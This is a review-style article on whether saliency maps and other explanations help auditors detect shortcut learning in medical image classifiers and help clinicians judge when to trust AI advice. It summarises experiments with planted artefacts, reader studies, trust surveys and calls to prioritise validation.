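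*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) compares two skin-lesion models that both had an AUC of 0.85. Grad-CAM and SHAP heatmaps raised the first suspicion that one of them was relying on the dark corners of the photographs, which could not be seen from the test score. The paper proposes using such maps as a warning, since a highlight on an irrelevant region could be a reason to ignore a prediction, though a highlight on the lesion is not yet a reason to accept one.

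But a map can also highlight a corner that the model didn't rely on, as happened with the uninformative watermark in Clark and colleagues' experiment. Brightening the dark corners and running the model again would be a simple way to check whether it relied on them.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

To measure how well heatmaps reveal shortcuts, researchers need a network with a known shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate age groups from X-rays of children's hands. In some training sets, they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays switched the prediction to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of cases, and as "normal" if this happened in less than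 10%.

The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 means identical. They counted scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The last column of the table compares the two networks' heatmaps for X-rays without a tag.

| Heatmap method | Match with the tag, network that uses it | Match with the tag, normal network | Similarity of the two networks' maps when there is no tag |
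|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Smoothed gradients | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag fairly well when the network used it, but they also highlighted it when the network didn't. An auditor who sees a bright tag therefore can't tell whether the network used it. If she looks only at X-rays without a tag, the maps have no tag to highlight. Three of the methods did give rather different maps for the two networks on those X-rays, but this is little help because heatmaps from two separately trained networks often differ anyway, as Arun and colleagues found, and an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison.

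Adebayo and colleagues also planted a pattern of stripes, with similar results. They planted a blurred background too, but none of the methods reliably revealed it. A blur has no outline that would stand out on a heatmap.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would recommend). For a model with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. Heatmaps made people more doubtful, lowering the median to 3, but not enough to reject the model. The median with heatmaps was still 3 when participants had been warned that there might be a shortcut. The only group to reject the model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses.

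*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, concluding that some explanation methods may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspects.

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, tested a wider range of methods on networks that detect an enlarged heart. They added one of three artefacts to between 0% and 100% of the positive X-rays: a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area along the bottom. The test images had the same artefacts in the same proportions, so the networks' AUC rose with the proportion of contaminated images and came close to 1 when every positive image had the artefact. A developer who looked only at the test score would have preferred the network trained on the most contaminated data.

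Sun and colleagues scored each heatmap by the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the top 10% of the map. A random map would score about 0.1. They used only images in which adding the artefact reversed the prediction, so they knew the network had relied on it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Very good on the tag, weak on the bright lines |
| Attri-Net | Best overall balance across the three artefacts |
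| Grad-CAM | Poor |
| Guided backpropagation | Poor, with similar scores whether or not the network used the artefact |

SHAP probably did well on the tag because a few superpixels can cover it completely, whereas long thin lines cut across many of them. SHAP outperformed both LIME and a method that generates altered X-rays.

The result for guided backpropagation seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found that it matched the tag best, but in their experiment it did so even when the network ignored the tag. A method that highlights printed text on any X-ray will seem excellent at detecting reliance on the tag unless it is also tested on a network that ignores the tag.

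Both experiments scored how well the maps covered a known artefact on average, and neither measured how many shortcuts an auditor would catch. Sun and colleagues' choice of images also favoured the methods, because every image contained an artefact that had determined the prediction.

A global map could spare the auditor having to pick the right image. Attri-Net, a network designed to be interpretable, produces a map for each disease showing what would have to change for the X-ray to look free of it, then bases its prediction on those maps alone. In *Attri-Net* (2024), researchers added the tag "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays with an enlarged heart. The text was clearly legible in the model's global map for that diagnosis and faintly visible in the one for fluid in the lungs, which often occurs together with an enlarged heart. A hospital's image processing, which Zech and colleagues suspected as a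 cue, would be much harder to recognize on any map than a tag with a fixed shape.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that correcting shortcuts often requires medical experts to label a lot of data. To reduce this work, it adds partly automated interpretability methods to a procedure that detects and corrects shortcuts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) benchmarks training methods that try to keep shortcuts separate from signs of disease.

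### Blurring mammograms inside and outside the marked regions

An auditor can also alter images without a particular shortcut in mind. Makino and colleagues blurred mammograms to find out whether networks and radiologists use the same kind of detail. Ten radiologists each read 720 examinations once, with each examination at one of nine levels of blur, from none to severe. Five networks read every examination at every level.

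Blurring made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that look like white specks. For soft tissue lesions, such as masses, blurring hardly affected the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less accurate. Analysing all lesions together would have hidden this difference.

Seven radiologists then outlined up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the examinations, and Makino and colleagues blurred only the inside or only the outside of these regions. For soft tissue lesions, blurring the outside reduced the networks' ability to separate cancers from other cases about as much as blurring the whole image. Blurring the inside had a smaller effect. Much of the fine detail the networks used was therefore outside the marked regions.

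Some of the effect may have come from the blur being unfamiliar. When Makino and colleagues also trained networks on blurred images, blurring no longer reduced the networks' ability to recognize soft tissue cancers. This suggests that the fine detail was dispensable, but makes it harder to say how much the original networks depended on it. The area outside the markings is also usually larger than the area inside, so blurring it changes more of the image. In their 2020 preprint, Makino and colleagues reported only 30 cases of malignant soft tissue lesions. They also claimed that networks and radiologists use different detail for microcalcifications, but called that evidence inconclusive in the published version.

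The experiment doesn't show whether the detail outside the markings is a shortcut. That detail may be a real sign of cancer that radiologists ignore, or it may help a network interpret the rest of the image.

### A map that pointed to useful signal

Researchers sometimes hope that a network has found information that doctors overlook. Nazari, Kluge and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven identification of diagnostically useful extrastriatal signal in dopamine transporter SPECT*, studied 3D scans that doctors use when they suspect Parkinson's disease. The scans use a radioactive tracer that binds to dopamine transporters, and doctors look for a reduced signal in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

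Nazari and colleagues trained three networks on scans from 1,006 patients and tested them on another 300. The network given the whole scan was 97.0% accurate and the one given only the striatum was 95.7% accurate, a difference of four patients that could easily be due to chance. The third was given the scan with the striatum cut out, along with a generous margin to remove any signal that had spilled over from it. It was still 69.3% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because this network was trained without the striatum, its accuracy is good evidence that the rest of the brain contains information about the label.

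To find out where, Nazari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that can highlight suppressors. The maps highlighted several regions outside the striatum, including the insula, parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and the pons in the brainstem. They compared the tracer signal in these regions between patients with and without a reduced striatal signal. In the test scans, only the insula had a significantly lower signal in patients with the reduction. The pons and the upper frontal lobe showed no significant difference even in the much larger training set. These two regions may be suppressors, part of a combined signal, or noise.

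The signal in the insula was a weak predictor by itself, with an AUC of 0.621 in the test scans. The label for each scan was an experienced reader's judgement of whether the striatum looked normal or reduced, so the networks learned to predict that judgement, and the AUC measures how well the insula signal predicted it rather than the disease. Nazari and colleagues would have preferred to use the clinical diagnosis after at least a year, but they had it for fewer than 10% of the patients. An earlier study they cite, by Pilotto and colleagues, gives better evidence that the insula matters for diagnosis. It compared 56 people diagnosed with Parkinson's disease with 54 people who had other kinds of tremor, and found that the insula was the best single region outside the striatum for detecting Parkinson's.

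## Experiments with clinicians using highlighted regions

Unlike an auditor, who looks for a classifier's faults across many images, a clinician has to decide whether to accept the classifier's answer for one patient's image. Researchers test whether a highlighted region helps with that decision by asking clinicians to diagnose images with known diagnoses, with and without the region highlighted, and comparing the results.

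### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

These experiments measure three outcomes that studies often merge. Stated trust is how much clinicians say they trust the system, usually on a rating scale. Agreement is the share of cases in which their final diagnosis matches the system's answer. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so researchers can measure it only if they include some wrong answers and count agreement with those separately. A clinician who accepts everything has perfect agreement and may report high trust, but repeats every error the system makes. Some studies use a proxy for trust. Cabitza and colleagues, for instance, used the confidence of 13 radiologists reading knee images, according to the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*.

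An invented example shows why the difference matters. A radiologist decides whether X-rays show pneumonia, with advice from a classifier. Without a heatmap, she accepts 80% of the classifier's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The heatmap makes all the answers more convincing, so she accepts 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If the classifier is right for 80 out of 100 patients, she diagnoses 76 patients correctly without the heatmap (64 of those 80 plus 12 of the other 20) and 82 with it (72 plus 10). The table adds two less accurate classifiers.

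| Classifier's accuracy | Radiologist's accuracy without the heatmap | With the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 82% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 68% | 66% |

In general, if a heatmap raises agreement by a percentage points for right answers and b for wrong ones, and the classifier is right in a share r of cases, the radiologist's accuracy changes by

a × r − b × (1 − r)

When a and b are equal, her accuracy falls only if the classifier is wrong more than half of the time. That error rate would be terrible across all cases, but it can easily occur within a group of them. For example, more than half of the positive findings from Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network in Vietnam were wrong, so an equal rise in agreement with the right and wrong findings would have lowered accuracy on them.

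The radiologist's accuracy rose from 76% to 82%, but the heatmap did not help her tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. The gap between how often she accepted right answers and how often she accepted wrong ones stayed at 40 points. Telling her that the classifier is usually right might have had the same effect. A heatmap that supports appropriate reliance would widen the gap.

### Heatmaps from deliberately biased models

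In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomized experiment in *JAMA* that tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a badly flawed model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that each clinician saw nine cases, and that 226 clinicians got heatmaps with the model's predictions while 231 got the predictions alone. Six of the nine cases came with a prediction, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024).

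Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that Jabbour and colleagues had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs, much as a faithful heatmap highlights the corner marker in the invented hospital example.

On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps reduced this loss by 2.3 points, a change that was not statistically significant.

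The heatmaps therefore recovered at most about a fifth of the lost accuracy, even though they showed a reason to distrust the model. This is the strongest evidence against expecting clinicians to use heatmaps to catch a model's mistakes. But it isn't evidence that heatmaps increased over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), since accuracy with the biased models was, if anything, slightly higher when heatmaps were shown.

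Jabbour explains that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it is meant to communicate. To benefit from a heatmap that colours the bones on an X-ray, a clinician has to know that the colours show what the model used, realize that bones provide little information about pneumonia, and discount the prediction. The clinician then still has to find the right diagnosis alone.

Software can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this without comparing heatmaps. In treatment decisions for respiratory failure, 125 clinicians saw inaccurate predictions and 134 had them withheld. Inaccurate predictions increased both missed and unnecessary treatments. Withholding them partly restored accuracy, to 55%, but the rate of missed treatments stayed elevated among clinicians who had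 not used AI before. They may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Arrows and boxes on chest X-rays

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, recruited 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Each participant reviewed eight chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On half of the X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supposedly determined the diagnosis. Some participants were told that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. A senior radiologist had actually prepared all the advice, including the arrows, and it was always correct.

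On the six X-rays that could be analyzed, arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologist physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). The radiologists had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the non-radiologists.

The physicians gave their diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with advice that was always correct, so their accuracy was simply their rate of agreement. Someone who accepted every suggestion without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore shows that arrows make physicians more likely to accept correct advice, but not whether they examined the X-rays better or just became easier to persuade. Gaube and colleagues used only correct advice to test an ideal case, and they expect that their participants would also have accepted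 wrong advice, as physicians did in their earlier study.

The study measured trust as part of an average of four ratings on a seven-point scale: agreement with the findings, usefulness, trust in the source, and willingness to consult it again. Arrows raised this average by 0.24 points among the non-radiologists and made no significant difference among the radiologists. Neither group became noticeably more confident in its own diagnoses.

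A later randomized experiment in the United States did include wrong advice. Its 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a fictional AI tool. The tool was right on six X-rays and wrong on two, chosen at random for each participant. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the tool's answer, which the researchers classed as a local explanation. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison, which they classed as a global explanation. The table gives the share of correct final diagnoses.

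| Advice | With boxes | With a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Only the difference for right advice was statistically significant. There were just 429 readings with wrong advice, against 1,306 with right advice, so the experiment could have missed a real harm. If these figures are accurate, boxes give accuracy 7.5 points higher than typical X-rays when the tool is right and 2.5 points lower when it is wrong. By the formula above, boxes would then give better overall accuracy unless the tool was wrong in more than three quarters of cases.

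The drop from one row to the next is much larger than either difference between columns. Every X-ray appeared with right advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others, so the drop isn't due to harder cases. It comes partly from right advice giving away the answer and partly from wrong advice misleading people, but we can't tell how much each contributed without a group that read the X-rays unaided. Neither kind of explanation enabled most physicians to recover from wrong advice.

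The researchers measured trust by how quickly physicians moved towards or away from the tool's answer. With boxes, physicians moved towards it faster, whether it was right or wrong, and spent about 19 seconds on the advice instead of 23. Their ratings of the tool's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a study that collected only ratings would have missed the boxes' effect on behaviour.

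### Heatmaps on retinal photographs

Radiologists drew the marks in both X-ray experiments above, whereas *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) used heatmaps computed from a neural network. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal photographs for damage from diabetes. They read some photographs unaided, some with the network's score for each grade of severity, and some with both the scores and a heatmap. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the heatmap's effect.

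For eyes with at least moderate damage, the scores raised doctors' accuracy from 79% to 88%, and adding the heatmap raised it to 89%, according to Ophthalmology 360. Across all grades, the heatmaps raised accuracy for patients who had the disease and lowered it for those who did not. The drop is probably because a heatmap colours something even in a healthy eye, and a doctor may mistake the coloured spot for a lesion. Most eyes in a screening programme are healthy, so a small loss of accuracy among them can outweigh a larger gain among diseased eyes.

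*Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier summary of the work with nine readers, reports how often readers chose the exact grade out of five when the eye was diseased. They were right 47.5% of the time unaided, 56.9% with scores, and 61.5% with scores and heatmaps. The network alone was right 57.5% of the time. For most cases the heatmap added nothing. It helped when the network was unsure, when the photograph was poor, and when there were signs that readers often miss, such as scars from laser treatment. In those cases it probably pointed to something the reader had overlooked, which is useful even if it explains little about the network.

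These figures divide patients by disease rather than by whether the network was right, so they don't measure appropriate reliance. *Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018) describes one photograph for which doctors did rely on the network appropriately. The eye had moderate damage, and two of the three doctors who graded it unaided saw none. The network's highest score was also for "no disease", but it gave some weight to "moderate", and all three doctors who saw the scores graded the eye correctly. They had no heatmap, but overruled the network's top answer because the scores showed its uncertainty. It's a single, hand-picked case, but it suggests that a few numbers can sometimes help doctors judge when to trust a network, which is what people hope heatmaps will do.

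### Outlined regions on skin lesions

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, reported all three outcomes separately. They asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles on magnified photographs, in three phases. The clinicians worked alone in the first and saw the system's diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw its reasons in words (such as "grey patterns"), the regions where it had found them, and how certain it was. The system outlined the regions in white because the dermatologists who advised on the design said rainbow-coloured heatmaps hid the lesion.

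| Measure | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system, all images | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanation did not significantly improve accuracy (p = 0.34), but it increased overall agreement with the system (p = 0.009). Agreement with wrong answers rose by about 5 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), so the explanation may have had no effect on over-reliance or increased it considerably. There were only two possible diagnoses, so each additional agreement with a wrong answer was an additional wrong diagnosis, and clinicians' accuracy on the images the system got wrong fell from 37% to 32%.

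Stated trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report a 17.5% increase, but their averages imply a rise from about 6.7 to 7.0, or about 3%. The 17.5% seems to be an average of the percentage changes for individual images. Such an average can overstate the increase, because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100% but a fall from 2 to 1 counts as only 50%.

Clinicians also reported nearly the same trust in uncertain answers as in confident ones (6.95 and 6.96), even though the third phase showed them how certain the system was. Trust varied much more with whether they agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't. Among images that both the clinician and the system classified as melanoma, trust was somewhat higher when the system's reasons overlapped with those the clinician had given unaided. Ratings like these may largely reflect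 how closely the system's output matched what the clinician already thought.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists as they diagnosed 16 images each. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis and 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013). Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Agreement also rose slightly, from 644 to 658 of 753 readings.

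All the dermatologists saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then again with the explanation, so the improvement may have come from the second look rather than the explanation. Giving half of them the explanation first would have separated the two effects.

Eye tracking showed that doctors fixed their gaze on more points per image when they disagreed with the system. With the plain diagnosis, they looked at 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the numbers were 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement may have made them look harder, or difficult images may have caused both the disagreement and the extra looking. The numbers may be higher with explanations only because there was more on the screen.

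### Scans of the brain, spine and breast

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, then 87.7% with an AI prediction, and then 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap of smoothed gradients. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. These results were much like those of the first melanoma study.

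Vatian, Zubanenko and colleagues report a much larger benefit in their 2025 conference paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Doctors Decision Support in Diagnosing Spinal Pathologies*. Five radiologists looked for slightly bulging discs on MRI scans of the lower back. With the scan alone, their sensitivity was 0.85 and their specificity 0.84. When they also saw the network's outline of the bulge and a Grad-CAM map, their sensitivity was 0.91 and their specificity 0.93.

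The outline alone shows a radiologist where the network found a bulge, and no group saw it without the map, so the outline could account for the entire benefit. The test also used only 20 cases. If healthy scans were as rare among them as in the full dataset (200 out of 1,500), there were about three, too few to produce a specificity of 0.84. Vatian and colleagues may have scored areas of the image instead of patients, in which case the figures are weak evidence of how many patients would get the right diagnosis.

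Explanations can also reduce clinicians' accuracy. In the breast cancer experiment of *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians were more accurate with each of four forms of AI advice than without AI. But with two of the forms that included explanations, they were about 7 percentage points less accurate than with the first form (p = 0.005 and p = 0.009).

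### When the answer and the explanation are right or wrong separately

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) describes a large experiment that accounted for errors in both the system's answers and its explanations. Participants saw heatmaps, explanations in words, or both. Explanations improved performance when right answers came with good explanations and wrong answers with poor ones. They could do harm when a right answer came with a misleading explanation or a wrong answer with a convincing one. Explanations in words led to over-reliance.

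This gives a practical reason to follow Jin and colleagues' advice and check whether convincing maps accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. Convincing maps did not do so in Chapagai and colleagues' test of a convolutional network. Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that passing this check may not be enough, because clinicians still followed their biased model when it gave wrong answers with maps that were plainly irrelevant to the lungs.

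Radiologists may do better when they can check the highlighted object directly. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, radiologists working out how far a cancer had spread used several kinds of explanation, including one that let them verify individual lesions. In interviews, they reported more confidence in the system when this explanation matched what they saw and less when it exposed an error, as appropriate reliance requires. The explanation did not help them judge how the system got from the lesions to a cancer stage. The study relied on observation and interviews without a controlled comparison, so it can't show that the radiologists' diagnoses improved.

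### Why the results differ

Clinicians usually see a highlighted region together with the classifier's answer, which gives them most of the information. The table separates the effects of the two for the experiments that allow it. All figures are in percentage points of accuracy, and the retinal figures cover only eyes with at least moderate damage.

| Images and clinicians | Change due to the system's answer | Further change with the region or explanation |
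|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, accurate model, 457 clinicians | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Chest X-rays, biased models, same clinicians | −11.3 | +2.3 |
| Retinal photographs, 10 ophthalmologists | +9 | +1 |
| Skin lesions, 116 clinicians | +6.1 | +0.9 |
| Brain MRI, 35 neurosurgeons | +5.2 | +0.8 |

The further changes are all small and positive. Comparing an unaided reading with one that has both the classifier's output and the map, as in the spinal study, counts the effect in the first column as the map's. The skin-lesion figure also reflects the reasons given in words and the system's certainty, so the outlined regions alone might have had a smaller effect.

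The effect of expertise depends on the kind of explanation. Understanding an arrow on an X-ray requires no special knowledge, and Gaube and colleagues found a significant benefit from arrows only among physicians who weren't radiologists. They suggest that radiologists already know where to look from the written findings. On one difficult X-ray, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists as well. The explanations for skin lesions used technical terms, and clinicians with more experience of such images gained slightly more from them (correlation 0.2). The eye-tracking study did not find this correlation. In the experiment with boxes, non-radiologists benefited only when the tool reported high confidence, and radiologists only when it reported low confidence. This pattern needs confirmation before anyone designs software around it.

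The experimenters also choose how often the system is wrong. Gaube and colleagues never showed a wrong answer, while a quarter of the answers in the experiment with boxes were wrong. By the formula above, the same change in behaviour can raise accuracy in one experiment and lower it in another. Seeing errors may also change how clinicians behave. Physicians in Gaube and colleagues' earlier study, who also saw wrong advice, rated the supposed AI 4.96 out of 7 when it gave correct advice without arrows. Physicians in the later study, who saw only correct advice, rated it 5.28 for the same advice. Ratings of the supposed human adviser hardly differed between the two studies, so physicians seem to have been less forgiving towards the AI.

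Reading conditions were artificial in most of these experiments. Physicians diagnosed a handful of X-rays on a website, knowing that no patient depended on the result. A radiologist with a long list of scans to read may rely on a highlighted region more to save time, or may ignore it. Someone who uses a system for only eight cases also cannot learn where it tends to fail, as regular users might.

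### A trial in routine screening

Trials in real clinics avoid the artificial conditions but usually test a complete system. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomized trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it, and false alarms did not increase. The software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and also marked suspicious areas. The trial tested the scores and marks together, so it is strong evidence for the system but can't isolate the effect of the marks. To do that, researchers would have to give some radiologists the risk scores without the marks.

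### Maps that clinicians have not tried

None of these experiments showed clinicians a random forest's importance map or a significance map. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of medical systems with their users. More than 80% used methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, typically with fewer than 25 clinicians. One of the evaluated systems used random forests, among other models, to predict complications after surgery. It showed physicians a list of the three factors that contributed most to a patient's risk, not a map of an image.

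The experiments with heatmaps and boxes are a poor guide to how clinicians would use these two maps. Each map is the same for every patient, so it doesn't directly show which of the classifier's answers to reject. The maps might still help indirectly, by prompting a doctor to check the patient's own values in the marked area. An experiment could test this by giving one group of doctors the classifier's answer with the map and another group only the answer, then counting how often each group rejects wrong answers.

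## What clinicians say about trust and what regulators ask for

Much of the support for the claim that explanations build trust comes from surveys and interviews. Clinicians' answers help a hospital predict whether its staff will use a system, but they can't show whether staff would follow it only when it is right.

### Seven studies of trust in imaging systems

For the 2024 review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rikard Rosenbacke and colleagues searched two databases in March 2023 and screened 778 articles. They found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust and classed seven of them as imaging studies.

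| Participants | What they judged | Measure of trust | Effect of explanations on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians in Taiwan | AI with and without explanations | Five-point scale | Increase |
| 86 UK radiographers | AI for reading images | Ten-point scale | Increase |
| 31 pathology professionals | Explanations for tissue images | Seven-point scale and interviews | Increase |
| 10 physicians | A brain tumour classifier | Five-point scale | Increase |
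| 223 physicians, 106 of them radiologists | Arrows on chest X-rays | Seven-point scale | None |
| 13 radiologists | Knee images | Six-point confidence score | None |
| 2 physicians | Three breast cancer systems | Combined impression and confidence | Unclear |

Trust rose in four of the seven studies, but this count gives a study of 10 physicians the same weight as one of 295. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or moderate to high in all ten studies. At least one of their labels is debatable, because they put Gaube and colleagues' experiment with arrows under "no effect" although the arrows raised non-radiologists' average rating by 0.24 points.

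In the Taiwanese survey, the largest of the seven, physicians who considered AI's results explainable were more willing to trust and use it. This association between two opinions could arise even if no explanation has ever changed anyone's mind, because enthusiasts may give high answers to both questions and sceptics low ones. A physician's willingness to use explainable AI in general is also weak evidence of how they would react to a patch of colour on a scan. The respondents all came from three hospitals, so physicians elsewhere may have different views.

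The pathology study, *The Explainability Paradox* (Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues, 2022), showed participants actual explanations for a program that helps pathologists estimate how many tumour cells contain Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Teaching slides from Masaryk University list five kinds of explanation: heatmaps, human-defined concepts, typical examples, counterfactuals, and a score for how far to trust the prediction. About 70% of participants agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, about 10% disagreed, and the rest were undecided.

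Even if all 31 participants answered, the sample is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 84%. The form of the question may also have raised the figure, because people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. People also find it hard to judge how much their own trust has changed and why. Evans and colleagues could have avoided both problems by having one group rate the program with explanations and another rate it without them.

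The study of knee images illustrates a further weakness of self-reports, because the radiologists' confidence had no association with their accuracy.

### What interviews add

In interviews and think-aloud studies, clinicians describe what they are doing and why, so researchers can learn how an explanation helps or fails. Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 evaluations and found that explanations generally increased trust and diagnostic confidence, but often added to clinicians' mental effort and often did not match how they reason.

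The most detailed accounts come from two studies of cancer drug prescribing by Naiseh and colleagues, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also reviewed. In the first (2021), the researchers interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists. Some skipped the explanations because they were uninterested, because reading them delayed the decision, or because they found them redundant, complex or irrelevant. Others misunderstood the explanations or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. Neither study used images, but clinicians could easily treat heatmaps the same way.

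Naiseh and colleagues then worked on remedies with eight participants. One remedy was to make clinicians confirm a decision before the software carries it out. This might stop people from skipping explanations, but it takes time, and delay was one of the reasons people skipped them.

The 41 practitioners in the second study (2023) found explanations easiest to understand when they showed similar past cases or described what would have changed the recommendation. Several said they would be reluctant to use the tool because some decisions took so much effort to understand.

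A heatmap also takes visual effort because it covers part of the scan, and a bright patch could hide a faint shadow in the lung. Chanda and colleagues avoided this problem on skin lesions by using white outlines. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, an overlay's opacity and position on the screen can change how a clinician responds, whether or not the explanation is accurate. Research on these effects is still at an early stage. A button that hides the heatmap would at least let the radiologist look at the scan first.

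Explanations are only one of the things clinicians want. Chen and colleagues surveyed physicians at three Taiwanese hospitals and received 282 responses, a 94% response rate. They identified regulatory standards, accuracy, fit with the workflow and clear results as the main factors in adoption. An explanation alone would therefore probably not persuade these physicians, but the list doesn't show whether they would value it more or less than evidence of accuracy. Researchers could find out by asking them to choose between a 90% accurate system without a heatmap and an 85% accurate system with one.

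### When trust and behaviour diverge

As with agreement, whether more stated trust is good depends on how often the system is right. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate, and that few reported whether the explanations were valid.

In Naiseh and colleagues' second study, practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Ratings can also fail to reflect a change in behaviour, as in the X-ray experiment with boxes.

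Ratings are better evidence of whether clinicians can read a map, how much it annoys them and whether they would switch it off. Developers need to know this, since even a faithful map is useless if everyone hides it, but few seem to ask. Fahad, Sadib and colleagues reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 in *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026). Most of the studies used explanation methods such as Grad-CAM, but only one evaluated explanations with clinicians. The review is probably only a rough guide, because the published text still contains a reminder to check the search numbers "before resubmission".

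### Whether validation should come first

In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They argued that current methods can't give doctors reliable reasons for a decision about an individual patient, and they warned against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

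They argue that a heatmap shows where a network found something important but not what it found there. If the map highlights the upper right lung, the network may have responded to an infection, the edge of a rib or the exposure of the image. A doctor who already suspects pneumonia will tend to assume it was the infection and be reassured, whether or not that is correct. Explanations can also be wrong, and a doctor has no way to check whether a particular one is.

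Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers test their systems thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals. Medicine already accepts some drugs whose mechanism is unclear, because trials have shown that they work. Ghassemi and colleagues still see a role for explanations in troubleshooting and auditing.

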